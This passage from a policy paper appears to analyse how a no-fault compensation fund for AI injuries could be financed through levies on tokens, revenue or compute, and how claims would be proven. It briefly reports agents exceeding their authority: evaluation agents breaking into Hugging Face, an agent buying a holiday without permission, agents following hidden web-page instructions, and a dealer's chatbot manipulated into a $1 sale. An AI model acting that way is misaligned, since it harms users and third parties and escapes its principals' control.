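| *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* | Insurers, national funds and groups of countries | Not specified | Depends on the layer | Not specified | Cross-border harm | Not settled |
| Frazier | AI developers and large adopters | Share of responsibility | After | Varies with responsibility | Costs to state governments | Not addressed |
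| Friedman | Other leading AI developers | Computing power, parameter count and revenue | After | Risk-rated, but mainly by size | Catastrophic damage the responsible company cannot pay | Yes, and they must first establish liability |

None of these designs sets a charge per API call or token. The mileage charge that Totaro and Raso suggest comes closest, because a company would pay more the more its vehicles were driven. Friedman's formula includes revenue, which usually grows with use, but developers would pay only after a catastrophe. Trout's government programme would base its charges on risk. The American bill to tax tokens would spend the proceeds on jobs.

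A usage-based compensation fund for AI would therefore have to combine features of several proposals. It could collect money in advance as Pearl suggests, measure use much as Totaro and Raso do, and cover the wider range of losses that Haykel has in mind. Such a fund would be harder to run than one for driverless cars. Regulators can count vehicles and miles fairly easily, and most crashes leave physical evidence, but an AI agent's mistake may leave only a log that the developer controls.

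## What should the levy be charged on?

A levy on driverless cars can be charged per mile, but most uses of AI have no unit as convenient. The main candidates for the unit are API calls, tokens, revenue, computing power and training runs.

*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) argues that officials must be able to verify a tax base from records or reports. If the aim is to discourage harm, the base should also be as close to the harmful activity as officials can measure. A compensation fund needs a base that is hard to avoid and that reaches most of the companies whose systems injure people, because otherwise the companies that pay the levy will cover injuries caused by those that don't.

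| Levy base | Can officials measure it? | How could a company avoid it? | Does it follow harm? | Whom does it miss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API calls | Yes, from server logs | Put more work into each call | Poorly | People using a developer's own app; private and internal use |
| Tokens | Partly, because models count them differently | Under-report them or split text differently | Somewhat, for similar uses | Privately run models; internal use, if only sold tokens count |
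| Revenue | Yes, from company accounts | Bundle AI with other products or sell through an affiliate | Weakly | Free, private and internal use |
| Computing power | Yes, at large data centres | Move the work abroad | Weakly | Small private systems; foreign data centres |
| Training runs | Yes, for the largest | Adapt an existing model | Poorly, for everyday injuries | Companies that only deploy models |

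### API calls and tokens

Counting API calls is simple because a developer's servers can log each one. But a customer could combine a hundred short questions into one call and cut the charge by 99 percent without using any less AI. The charge would also be the same for translating a menu as for recommending a drug dose, which could do more harm. And it would miss people who use a developer's own app, as the teenagers in the Character.AI cases did.

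Tokens measure the amount of work better, because longer tasks use more of them, but they are not a standard unit. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), a paper that favours research on token taxes, explains that the count for a sentence depends on its language and on the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. According to the newsletter The AI Daily Brief, Mandarin takes two to three times as many tokens as English, and some languages with little training text take 10 to 15 times as many. A clinic whose patients speak one of those languages could therefore pay ten times as much as an English-speaking clinic for the same conversation.

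A compensation fund could probably define a token well enough to charge a levy on it. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the think tank American Action Forum, doubts that anyone can do this for a tax. "If you can't identify the base of a tax, you're in trouble," he told Bloomberg Government. But a fund could require every developer to count text with the same tokenizer. Administrators could then set a separate rate for each language, much as Irwin and colleagues suggest for token taxes.

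Cheating is harder to prevent. Irwin and colleagues describe how a developer could report fewer tokens by splitting the same text in a different valid way, or by leaving out tokens that customers never see. They suggest having the cloud company that runs the model check the developer's count. If that fails, officials could charge a standard amount based on average use of that type of model. As a last resort, outside auditors would inspect how the model produced its answers. The first two methods are still unsolved research problems, so for now officials would have to rely on the audits, which are intrusive.

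The token count is even less informative for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Trout and colleagues note that these models can use orders of magnitude more tokens for a slight gain in performance. Suppose an ordinary model answers a medical question in 500 tokens and a reasoning model uses 10,000. Under a per-token levy, the reasoning model's developer would owe 20 times as much, even if the extra steps made a dangerous answer less likely.

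A fixed charge per token also becomes a larger share of the price as prices fall. If the price of a million tokens fell from $2 to 20 cents, a 2-cent levy would rise from 1 percent of the price to 10 percent. At a price of 2 cents, the levy would double the customer's cost. The AI Daily Brief puts the recent fall in token prices at roughly 200-fold a year. Even if prices fell much more slowly, administrators would have to change the rate often.

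A rate that sounds small can also be many times the price of the tokens themselves. Tom Steyer, as a candidate for governor of California, proposed charging large AI companies "a fraction of a cent" for each unit of data they process, but didn't specify the fraction. If the unit were a token, even a hundredth of a cent would come to $100 per million tokens, 50 times the assumed price of $2.

### Revenue

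Charging the levy on revenue would solve several of these problems. Companies already record revenue and auditors check it, and a percentage charge adjusts when prices change. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a 3 percent federal tax on revenue from model use and, Osmonbekov reports, called it a "reasonable solution" to AI-driven unemployment. A 3 percent charge on the $80 billion of revenue implied by the illustrative budget would raise $2.4 billion, three times what the compensation fund needs.

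The biggest gap in a revenue levy is free use. A chatbot can give harmful advice to someone who has never paid for it, and the levy would collect nothing for that conversation. A company could also include AI in an office software package at no extra charge, and officials would then have to decide how much of the package's price to attribute to AI.

A high price is also a poor sign of danger. A bank might pay a lot for a model that summarises internal reports, while a cheap companion app talks to lonely teenagers for hours at night. The levy would fall mainly on the bank's supplier, although the app is probably more likely to injure someone.

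### Computing power and training runs

Computing power is harder to hide, at least in large data centres. Officials could measure it in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs, or estimate it from electricity use. Irwin and colleagues accept that a FLOP tax may be easier to audit than a token tax. They prefer tokens partly because the computing power a model uses changes when it becomes more efficient. If a developer halves the FLOPs needed to write 1,000 tokens, its FLOP tax also halves, even though the customer receives the same output and the risk of a harmful answer might not change.

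Officials could also base the levy on electricity, which they can meter without knowing what each customer was doing, much as New Zealand taxes petrol. A House bill from Representative Andrea Salinas would charge 1 cent per kilowatt-hour to data centres with more than 1 megawatt of capacity. According to Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, Salinas expects this to raise $1.76 billion a year, which implies 176 billion kilowatt-hours. A compensation fund that needed $800 million a year could therefore charge about 0.45 cents per kilowatt-hour.

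An electricity levy would charge many companies that had nothing to do with AI injuries, because data centres also store photographs and stream films. Faivre and Cen point out that AI is hard to separate from other work, since even an ordinary search engine can produce data that developers later use for training. Some developers might also move their computing abroad.

A training run creates or improves a model by adjusting it to large amounts of data. The largest runs are expensive and require a great deal of computing power, which the EU's AI Act already uses as a rough guide to a model's capability and risk. A fee per run could help prepare for rare disasters, but it would be a bad way to pay for everyday injuries, because the fee would be the same for a model with a billion users as for an equally large model with a thousand.

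Faivre and Cen add that a tax on all training could discourage smaller companies from adapting a general model to their own needs. A hospital software firm, for example, might use the model without extra training on dosage rules. A fee limited to very large training runs would avoid most of this problem, but it would collect nothing from firms that adapted models carelessly.

The choice of base can greatly change a developer's bill. Suppose one developer sells a coding model to businesses and another runs a companion chatbot that is mostly free. The table shows how an $800 million levy would be split between them, using assumed shares.

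| Levy base | Coding developer's share | Coding developer pays | Companion developer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests, including those from apps | 20% | $160 million | $640 million |
| Tokens | 75% | $600 million | $200 million |
| Revenue | 95% | $760 million | $40 million |
| Computing power | 85% | $680 million | $120 million |
| Training runs, one each | 50% | $400 million | $400 million |

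If each developer caused $300 million of the fund's $600 million in claims, a revenue levy would collect only $40 million from the companion developer. A training levy would charge the two developers equally, but this would match the harm only by coincidence, since the charges would stay the same if the companion chatbot caused all the injuries.

### Use that nobody buys

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. No customer had ordered the work, so a levy on customer use would not have applied to it. A levy on all the computing power OpenAI used, or on every token its models processed, would have applied, but the amount charged for the agents' activity might still have been tiny compared with the damage.

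OpenAI was at least easy to identify. A fund that compensated victims of such a break-in could seek repayment from the developer, even if it had collected no levy on the evaluation. Cost recovery is therefore especially important for internal use. Developers could also pay a levy on the market value of the tokens their own staff and experiments use, although they would have to record that use separately.

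Open-weight models are harder to cover. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a private copy. That use may not involve an API call, bill or cloud company from which to get a count. Irwin and colleagues recommend research on monitoring hardware and an international registry of advanced chips. A registry might reveal a bank that runs thousands of chips, but it would be unlikely to reveal someone running a small model on a home computer.

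Charging the developer for releasing a model's weights would be simple, but nobody could know in advance how much people would use the model or for what. Charging large companies that deploy it makes more sense, because they know how much they use it and profit from it. Small private users would still pay no levy, and the fund would have to decide whether to compensate their victims anyway, as the international oil fund had to after the Gulfstream spill.

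A levy is easier to collect from foreign providers if they charge their customers. Irwin and colleagues would collect a token tax where the customer is billed, regardless of where the model runs. A French hospital that used an American model would then contribute to a French fund. Users of a free foreign chatbot aren't billed, so officials would need another way to make its owner pay, such as making payment a condition of offering the service in their country.

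The AI Daily Brief warns that taxing American providers would encourage business customers to switch to foreign ones. This concern is serious for a large tax that foreign providers can escape, but less serious for a 1 percent levy, which is too small to persuade most companies to change models. Political retaliation may be a greater risk. When European countries taxed digital services, the United States threatened them with tariffs, and Irwin and colleagues expect similar pressure over token taxes.

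### Does harm rise with use?

A charge on use is based on the assumption that more use brings more injuries. Trout and colleagues tested something close to this by comparing the growth of AI incidents with the growth of AI use from 2023 to 2025, looking for an equivalent of road deaths per mile driven. The analysis came from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which employs the lead author. The company sells AI insurance, so it has a commercial interest in showing that insurers can cover AI.

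They set each data series to 1 in its starting year, normally 2023, then averaged the series into two indices.

| Index | Data series | Level in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | Public reports in the AI Incident Database; OpenAI's moderation data; Anthropic's account bans and child-safety reports; lawsuits over generative AI | 3.77 |
| Use | Gemini's monthly users; ChatGPT's weekly users; ChatGPT's daily messages; tokens processed across several providers; business spending on model APIs, counted twice | 19.26 |

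Incidents grew almost fourfold while use grew about 19-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell to 19.6 percent of their 2023 level by 2025. The ratio still fell when Trout and colleagues removed any one series, to between 11.2 and 30.9 percent of its 2023 level. When they removed each possible pair, it fell in 35 of 36 cases. The exception excluded both public incident reports and lawsuits, so the only remaining measure of incidents was company disclosures, which had very little data for 2023.

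Those tests cannot fix the incident index's main weakness, that it doesn't measure injuries. A lawsuit is an allegation, and an account ban may show that a company stopped someone before any harm occurred. The incident database relies heavily on news coverage. If minor AI failures become common and journalists lose interest in them, reported incidents per unit of use will fall even if people are injured at the same rate. Trout and colleagues suspect that under-reporting has grown and warn that three years of data are too few to establish a trend.

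The size of the fall also depends on which series are compared. Public incidents relative to business spending on APIs fell by 91 percent. OpenAI's moderation reports and actions grew 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025 while ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so that ratio fell by only about 12 percent. This second comparison covers one company and one year, and better detection may have increased reports. But it is the only comparison in which both figures come from the same company, and it gives much weaker evidence that AI is becoming safer per use.

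### What this means for the rate

If the main result is roughly right, a fixed charge per unit would soon raise far too much. Suppose a fund broke even in 2023 by collecting $10 million and paying 1,000 claims of $10,000 each. This example ignores running costs and assumes that claims grow as fast as the incident index.

| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Levy collected | $10.0 million | $192.6 million |
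| Number of claims | 1,000 | 3,770 |
| Cost at $10,000 per claim | $10.0 million | $37.7 million |
| Levy divided by cost | 1.0 | 5.1 |

The fund would collect about five times what it needed in 2025. The range from the tests that removed one series is three to nine times. The vaccine fund built up its surplus over decades, but an AI fund could do the same in two years.

This calculation assumes that the average claim costs the same in both years. The surplus would disappear if that average rose from $10,000 to about $51,000, or if a single loss of $155 million occurred while every other claim still cost $10,000.

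Trout and colleagues see signs that the worst incidents are becoming more costly. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy. By 2025, a Minnesota solar company was suing Google over false statements in its AI search results, which allegedly cost the company tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Families have also filed wrongful death suits that could settle for millions. These cases are too few to show how much the average loss has risen, but a fund has to pay the total, and a few very large claims could make up most of it.

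Recalculating the rate every year, as the international oil fund does, would help prevent both surpluses and shortfalls. In the example above, a rate of 2 cents per million tokens in 2023 would fall to about 0.4 cents in 2025 if severity stayed constant. Administrators should reduce the rate more slowly than the raw figures suggest, to allow for injuries that people haven't yet reported.

Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers consider how much AI a company uses, as well as its revenue or number of employees. They note that use tends to jump when a company moves from a trial to everyday operation, which revenue and headcount could miss. They would also adjust the price for the type of system, its safeguards and the industry that uses it. Their advice supports basing the levy partly on use, but gives little support to charging the same rate for every token.

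### The bill to tax tokens

The *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), which Representative Greg Casar introduced in August as H.R. 10044, would calculate a developer's tax separately on its tokens and its revenue, then charge the higher amount. PRIA's summary of the bill gives starting rates of 2 percent of the fair market value of tokens processed and 3 percent of payments for AI services. The revenue calculation would also include certain transactions with related companies, making it harder to hide revenue in an affiliate. Some research and nonprofit uses would be exempt.

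Casar included both measures to stop companies from gaming the system by changing definitions, according to an interview excerpt on TaxProf Blog. The token measure could also cover some free use. Suppose a developer earns $10 billion from AI and processes tokens that would have sold for $20 billion, because half of its use is free. It would owe $300 million based on revenue or $400 million based on tokens, and would pay the larger amount.

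However, because the rate on revenue is higher, the token calculation raises the bill only when the tokens are worth more than one and a half times the taxed revenue. If the same developer's tokens were worth $14 billion, the levy would be $280 million calculated on tokens and $300 million calculated on revenue. The developer would owe the larger amount, so its $4 billion of free use would add nothing to the bill.

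It also matters whether the tax covers tokens processed or only tokens sold. PRIA describes the base as tokens processed, which could include a developer's experiments. But *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Greg Casar, describes it as the value of the tokens companies sell, which would leave out most internal use. A compensation fund's founding law would need to specify which definition applies, because OpenAI's evaluation agents would count only under the first.

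For open-weight models, the company deploying the model would pay, but only if it used the model to reduce workforce costs. That rule fits a bill about jobs but would be a poor one for a compensation fund, because a clinic that added an open-weight chatbot without reducing those costs would pay nothing, however many patients the chatbot harmed.

All the money would go to a new Work Protection Administration, which would give grants to create jobs in areas such as childcare, housing and infrastructure. The tax rates would rise with unemployment. Someone injured by an AI system would have no claim on the money, and a sharp increase in injuries would not change the rates.

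### What the token tax debate leaves out

Most of the 2026 debate over taxing AI concerns lost jobs and tax revenue. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists taxes on tokens, AI revenue, chips, electricity and cloud computing among the options. In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, Gordon and Patel complain that lawmakers have started choosing a tax before deciding what they want it to achieve. Whether a base is sensible can depend on the tax's purpose.

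Brookings' *Future tax policy* recommends taxing tokens only when they reach final users and exempting sales between businesses. Otherwise, companies at several stages of production could each pay the tax and pass it on, which would make AI products less competitive. Irwin and colleagues agree. But if a compensation fund copied that exemption, it would collect nothing when a hospital bought access to a model, even though a mistake by the model could kill a patient.

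A fund can avoid repeated charges, without exempting businesses, by collecting the levy only from the developer. Suppose a developer charges a software firm $100 for AI, and the firm charges a hospital $300 for the finished product. A 1 percent levy on both sales would raise $4. If only the developer paid, the levy would be $1, and the software firm would owe nothing on its sale to the hospital. The fund could still recover money from the software firm if the firm's poor design caused an injury.

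Some objections to token taxes have little force against a compensation levy. ITIF's *Taxing AI compute would be a mistake* argues that automation has not been the main cause of labour's falling share of income, so taxing computing power would not address the real problem. Even if that is correct, people injured by AI would still need compensation. Sean Bray of the Tax Foundation objects more broadly that any special tax on AI would hurt innovation and competitiveness, according to Bloomberg Government. That objection also applies to a compensation levy, although the effect should be much smaller at 1 percent than at 10 percent.

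In *Start collecting an AI "token tax" now*, Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, proposes a charge of around 10 percent. He would put the money in a protected fund for displaced workers and decide later how to distribute it. If a compensation fund postponed its payment rules, injured people would not know what they could claim, and administrators could not set a sensible rate without knowing which injuries to cover.

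For everyday injuries, the best starting point is probably a modified version of Casar's formula. Model providers would pay the same percentage of either their revenue or the market value of all the tokens they processed, whichever was higher. Free and internal use would then count whenever it raised the value of the tokens above revenue. Large companies running open-weight models themselves would pay on the value of their own tokens. Administrators would reset the percentage each year and could charge more for medical advice than for translation. To apply different rates, providers would need to know what their customers were doing, so business customers might have to declare their main uses, as they already do when they buy insurance.

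## Who could claim, and how would they prove that AI caused the harm?

Even if claimants did not have to prove fault, they would have to prove that the fund covers them and that an AI system caused their injury. That may be the hardest part of many cases. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), from a University of Minnesota law journal, argues that negligence and wrongful death claims over chatbots will probably be decided on causation and depend heavily on the facts of each case.

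### The steps of a claim

Claims staff would start by checking whether the fund covers the AI system. The simplest rule would be to cover any system whose provider pays the levy. But that rule would exclude people harmed by an untraceable copy of an open-weight model, so the fund might offer them more limited cover. Road accidents provide a precedent, since EU law requires every member state to have a body that compensates victims of uninsured or unidentified vehicles.

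Staff would then check that the fund covers the injury. Death, physical injury, diagnosed psychiatric illness and the loss of a specific sum of money are fairly clear categories. Other harms are much vaguer. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that recent state lawsuits also allege damage to critical thinking. Nearly every user could claim for that, and nobody knows how to price it.

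A fund could handle proof of causation in three main ways. Under a fixed schedule, anyone who shows that a listed event happened receives a set payment. Under a presumption, the fund accepts that AI caused the injury if certain facts are present, unless evidence points to another cause. The vaccine injury table works this way. The third way is to require each claimant to prove that AI probably caused the injury.

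The fund would next calculate the payment and subtract anything the claimant had already received from an insurer or as a refund. The Dutch fund for victims of violent crime does this and publishes a list of injuries with the maximum payment for each. A claimant who disagreed with the decision would need an independent appeal. A written review would be enough for a $500 loss, since a hearing would cost more than the claim. Serious injuries would justify a hearing and access to a court.

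### An agent that spends money without permission

Suppose a customer asks an AI agent to find the price of a holiday, and the agent buys the holiday for $10,000. The bank statement shows the loss. The developer's record of the agent's actions should show whether the agent asked for approval and what the customer replied.

A fixed schedule would work well for unauthorised purchases by AI agents. The fund would repay the purchase price, less any refund from the seller. The main difficulty is vague instructions, because it is unclear whether a customer who wrote "sort out my holiday" gave permission to pay. The fund could treat every payment as unauthorised unless the customer had approved the seller and a maximum price. This rule would leave little to dispute and encourage developers to make their agents ask for approval before paying.

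Some of these customers may already have protection. American law generally limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised charges to $50, but a bank could argue that customers who log an agent into their accounts have authorised whatever it buys.

### A chatbot linked to a suicide

In October 2026 the litigation group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three new lawsuits against OpenAI, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. A fund could not presume that a chatbot contributed to every suicide among its users. If 50 million people used a chatbot and 14 in every 100,000 died by suicide each year, roughly the American rate, 7,000 users would die each year even if the chatbot had no effect. Paying $250,000 for each death, as the vaccine programme does, would cost $1.75 billion a year, more than twice the $800 million budget in the earlier illustration.

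The fund would need a much narrower trigger, such as messages in the final weeks that encouraged self-harm or explained how to do it. Even a complete chat log can be ambiguous. In the case of Adam Raine, a teenager whose parents are suing OpenAI, ChatGPT reportedly gave 74 suicide warnings but also mentioned a method of suicide 243 times, so lawyers for either side could use the log as evidence.

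The best approach is probably to combine individual proof with presumption. A family would have to prove that the harmful messages existed, and the fund would then presume that they contributed to the death. But this presumption would rest on much less research than those in the vaccine table. Lawmakers would be deciding to give families the benefit of the doubt, and they should say so openly.

Some questions would be the same in all claims about a particular model, such as whether it tended to agree with users who expressed suicidal thoughts. California courts have begun handling similar claims together. Tech Justice Law says one family's case over a ChatGPT user's death joined others in a coordinated proceeding in February 2026. A fund could likewise study each model once and use the findings in every claim about it.

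### A cyberattack carried out with a model's help

In November 2025, Anthropic reportedly caught Chinese state-backed hackers using its Claude model to spy on dozens of targets around the world. Trout and colleagues say the model carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical operations without human intervention.

That percentage does not measure causation. The victims would probably have suffered anyway if the hackers could have done the same work by hand in another month, but if the hackers lacked the skill or the staff, the model made the attack possible. Investigators would have to judge what the hackers could have done without AI, and may know very little about the hackers.

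Individual victims of a cyberattack could not prove that AI caused the harm, because they see only the break-in and not the hackers' conversations with a model. The model's developer may have a record of those conversations, but if the hackers ran an open-weight model on their own computers, nobody else will have one. A general presumption that AI was involved would be worse, because the fund would end up paying for almost every cyberattack as more hackers use AI.

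A more practical rule would require an official finding that AI had made a particular attack possible or much more damaging. People whose data the hackers stole could then receive a fixed payment, without each having to prove what the model did. Businesses can buy cyber insurance, so the fund could leave most of their losses to insurers. If the fund covered those losses instead, a few large companies might take most of the money.

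### A biased decision repeated thousands of times

Suppose a lender's AI system assesses 20,000 applicants from one ethnic group and rejects 8,000 of them. An unbiased system would have rejected 6,000, so 2,000 people were denied loans because of bias. Statistics can establish that total, but not which of the 8,000 rejected applicants would have been approved without the bias.

Each rejected applicant has a 25 percent chance of being one of the 2,000 people harmed by the system's bias. If the fund required proof that bias was more likely than not the cause of a rejection, every claim would fail, even though the system had certainly harmed 2,000 people. Tran describes many AI harms as diffuse in this way and concludes that holding individual companies liable cannot fully deal with them.

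The fund could instead pay each person in proportion to the probability that AI caused their loss. If losing a loan cost $4,000, each of the 8,000 people would receive $1,000. The $8 million total would equal the harm done, but 6,000 people would be paid without having been harmed, and the other 2,000 would get only a quarter of their loss.

With software, administrators have a better option, because they can run the same applications through a corrected system and see which decisions change. Experts may disagree about how to correct the system, and each corrected version could change different decisions. The fund might pay the full amount to applicants whom most corrected versions would have accepted and less to those whom only some would have accepted.

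Most of these applicants would never suspect they had a claim. The fund would have to find them in the lender's records and pay them an amount set in advance. The Netherlands used flat payments after its childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents for fraud with the help of a risk-scoring algorithm. The government offered each recognised victim at least €30,000.

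### The evidence and who holds it

In most of these cases, the claimant can prove the loss, but someone else has the evidence of what the AI did. The table draws largely on the records that Trout and colleagues recommend for insurance claims.

| Evidence | What it can show | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, bank or employment records | The injury and its cost | Claimant |
| Inputs and outputs | What the user asked and how the system replied | Developer or deployer |
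| Model version and settings | Which system produced the reply | Developer |
| Tool calls | What an agent bought, sent, changed or deleted | Developer or deployer |
| Approval records | Whether a person agreed to the action | Deployer |
| System prompt and retrieved documents | What instructions and facts the deployer supplied | Deployer |
| Safety filter records | Whether a filter was on and what it blocked | Developer |
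| Outside web pages | Whether hidden text misled the agent | Website owner, if the page still exists |

A system prompt is the standing instructions that a business gives a model before any customer uses it. A tool call is a request from the model to another program, such as a payment service. Trout and colleagues warn that without records of both, claims staff would have "little more than the policyholder's own narrative" to go on. A compensation fund would have the same problem with claimants.

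Records will not always be enough to prove what caused the harm. For example, an agent might have followed hidden instructions on a web page that the owner later changed. Researchers are developing ways to examine a model's internal processing, but Trout and colleagues consider these tools too immature for assessing claims and note that developers would be reluctant to give outsiders the necessary access.

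### Making developers hand over their records

A developer that pays the levy could still lose or withhold evidence. The law creating the fund could require every contributor to keep certain records until the deadline for claims has passed. Developers would also have to keep old versions of their models so that investigators could test them.

The most useful sanction would be a presumption against any company that fails to produce its records. If a developer could not supply the log of a disputed purchase, the fund would accept the customer's account, pay the claim and recover the money from the developer. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive similarly requires courts to presume that a product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to. The directive covers software and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026.

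Companies might still avoid investigating their own failures. Trout and colleagues report signs that companies with cyber insurance hide forensic findings so that nobody can use them as evidence of negligence. The researchers want governments to change the rules on what companies must disclose in court so that companies have less reason to hide what went wrong.

One way to do this would be to bar claimants from using a company's report to the fund as evidence in a lawsuit. But that could deprive a badly injured person of the best evidence against the company. A fairer rule would protect the company's analysis of its mistakes but let the court see the underlying logs.

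People tell chatbots things they would not tell their families, so the fund should see only the conversations relevant to a claim. Developers could also store a digital fingerprint of each conversation, a short code calculated from its text. If a user submitted a saved copy, staff could recalculate the code and detect any change, even if the developer had deleted the conversation.

### When several companies contributed

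If the fund pays the claimant first and recovers the money afterwards, it will need a way to divide the cost between the developer and the deployer.

Trout and colleagues suggest rerunning the prompts on the original model, without the software that another company built around it. Suppose a hospital's system recommended a dangerous dose. If the original model gives the correct dose in 98 of 100 trials but the hospital's system gets it wrong in 60 of 100, the added software is the more likely cause. Investigators could then check whether the software company supplied an outdated document or trained the model on bad data.

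Few claims would be large enough to justify this work. For small losses, the fund could use fixed shares, such as half from the developer and half from the deployer, and let either company pay for an investigation if it disagreed. A strict no-fault fund would pay even users whose own mistakes contributed to the harm, such as a patient who carelessly ignored a warning, but lawmakers could reduce the payment for someone who had knowingly disabled a safeguard.

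### Deliberate misuse and false claims

A fund should not pay people who use AI to hurt others, but it could still pay their victims. German law offers a model. When motor insurance does not cover a driver who deliberately hits someone, a guarantee fund financed by insurers can compensate the victim.

Claims are harder to decide when the AI is only part of the cause. In February 2026 a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in Canada. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* that survivors accuse OpenAI of giving the shooter "substantial assistance and encouragement" and failing to alert the police. Months before the shooting, the company had considered contacting the police about the shooter's violent conversations but closed the account instead, and the shooter opened another one.

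If ChatGPT's answers helped the shooter, a fund could treat the victims' injuries as harm that AI caused. But the accusation that the company failed to warn the police concerns a human decision, and judging it requires asking what a reasonable company would have done. A no-fault fund is badly suited to that question, so victims would still need a court to decide it.

Some people would also try to create their own losses. Haykel describes how, in 2023, users manipulated a car dealer's chatbot into agreeing to sell a Chevrolet worth about $70,000 for $1. A customer could trick an agent into overpaying a friend's business and then claim the money back from the fund. The fund could refuse claims for losses that people caused on purpose, check a random sample of small claims, and look for sellers who appear in claims unusually often.

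AI also makes it easier to file claims, good or bad. Stanford researchers examined civil lawsuits filed this year in two California counties, excluding debt collection cases. More than a third showed signs of AI use, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers*. Easier filing could help people with genuine injuries who can't afford a lawyer, but a fund would need enough staff to handle the extra work.

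### How many people might claim?

Lawsuits give a rough idea of the demand for compensation. In November 2025, *Tracker of Tort Lawsuits v. AI companies* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025) counted 13 product liability suits and six defamation suits against AI companies. By September 2026, OpenAI alone faced more than 50 suits alleging psychological harm, injury or death, according to Harrison Dupré. In October, it received another 13 complaints in two days, eight from states and five from private claimants.

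These filings allege harms that have not been proven, and they are a poor count of injuries. For example, survivors and families from Tumbler Ridge filed 37 suits over one attack. Bernard and Hendrix explain that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims, so most of the states' case would fall outside a compensation fund.

Broader counts are even less useful. EconoTimes' *J.S. Held Adds 42 AI Disputes as Scrutiny Extends to Corporate Oversight* (2026) reports that the consulting firm J.S. Held was tracking 468 AI disputes by the end of September 2026, including 115 filed that year. But J.S. Held (2026) said in July that copyright and similar disputes dominated new filings.

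If a fund paid $250,000 for each of 50 injury suits, the total would be $12.5 million, about 2 percent of the $600 million in yearly claims assumed earlier. But claims could far outnumber lawsuits, because many people who wouldn't sue over a $500 loss would fill in a short form. The fund's rules on causation could therefore affect its finances more than the number of people now in court.

### A fund that ran short

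A charge per unit can fail to keep up with claims, as it has for the Black Lung Disability Trust Fund in the United States. The fund, created in 1978, pays miners disabled by coal dust when no mining company can be made to pay. Coal companies finance it through a tax of $1.10 per ton from underground mines and 55 cents per ton from surface mines, capped at 4.4 percent of the price.

The tax has usually brought in less than the fund spends on benefits, administration and debt payments. The fund has borrowed from the Treasury almost every year since 1979, and Congress wrote off about $6.5 billion of its debt in 2008. A 2018 GAO report found that the fund borrowed another $1.3 billion in 2017 to repay earlier loans.

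Rules on causation added to the fund's costs. In 1972 Congress created a presumption in favour of miners who had worked underground for at least 15 years and had a disabling lung condition. It removed the presumption for new claims in the early 1980s, when the fund was already in debt, and restored it in 2010. The presumption helped sick miners who could not prove exactly what had damaged their lungs, but each change to it altered how much the fund owed.

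The tax base then shrank. American coal production fell by about half between 2008 and 2023, while miners continued to claim for illness caused by dust they had breathed decades earlier. AI use is growing quickly, so a new fund would not face this problem at first, but it could later if customers moved to privately run models that the levy did not cover while people were still claiming for older injuries.

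Miners kept receiving benefits because the fund could borrow. An AI fund without that power would have to reduce everyone's payments, as the international oil fund did after the Prestige spill, or pay the people with the most serious injuries first. Lawmakers should choose between these options before the money runs short, while nobody yet knows who would lose.

### Starting with unauthorised transactions

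Haykel suggests a pilot for unauthorised transactions by financial agents above a minimum amount. This would avoid most of these difficulties because a fixed schedule suits such losses. Haykel also argues that a narrow pilot would provide operating experience for a broader fund.

A pilot could provide good data on prices fairly quickly. If claims were independent, the number in a year would typically vary by about its square root. For a pilot averaging 1,000 claims a year, that is about 32 claims, or 3 percent, while for a fund averaging ten deaths a year, it is about three deaths, or 32 percent. However, one faulty update could cause thousands of bad purchases on the same day, so the real number of claims would vary more.

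A minimum claim amount would keep out trivial claims, but it could also let a developer ignore a large loss spread over many people. If a million customers each lost $5 to the same fault, the total loss would be $5 million, but none of them could claim under a $50 minimum. The pilot should therefore require developers to refund small losses automatically when many customers have the same problem.

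The pilot's greatest weakness is that it would test the easiest kind of claim. Success with mistaken purchases would show very little about whether the fund could handle claims over a suicide or a cyberattack. A second pilot could cover dosage errors by AI systems in a few hospitals, which already keep detailed records of what patients received and what happened to them. It would produce fewer claims, but it would test whether staff can separate the effects of the AI from those of the illness and the doctor's decisions. Lawmakers should look at those results before extending the fund to injuries in general.

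## Would such a fund raise safety spending or reduce it?

A fund could pay every claim promptly and still leave the public worse off if it led developers to take less care and more people were hurt. This depends mainly on what share of the cost of the harm it causes each developer has to pay. Nobody has tested this on an AI fund, but a simple model shows why the design of the levy matters, and there is evidence on how petrol stations, drivers and employers respond to similar arrangements.

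### How much care each levy encourages

Suppose a developer spends x dollars on safety for each unit of AI it sells, and each unit causes expected harm of h(x) dollars. Harm falls as x rises, but each extra dollar prevents less than the one before. The best level of safety spending minimizes x + h(x), the combined cost of safety and harm. At that level, one more dollar of spending prevents one dollar of harm, so h′(x) = −1, where h′(x) is the rate at which harm changes as spending rises.

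A developer that had to pay for all the harm it caused would choose this level, because its total cost would be x + h(x).

If the levy is fixed in advance, the developer owes t dollars per unit whatever its safety record. If it also spends x dollars per unit on safety, its total cost is x + t, so a developer that cared only about minimizing this cost would spend nothing on safety.

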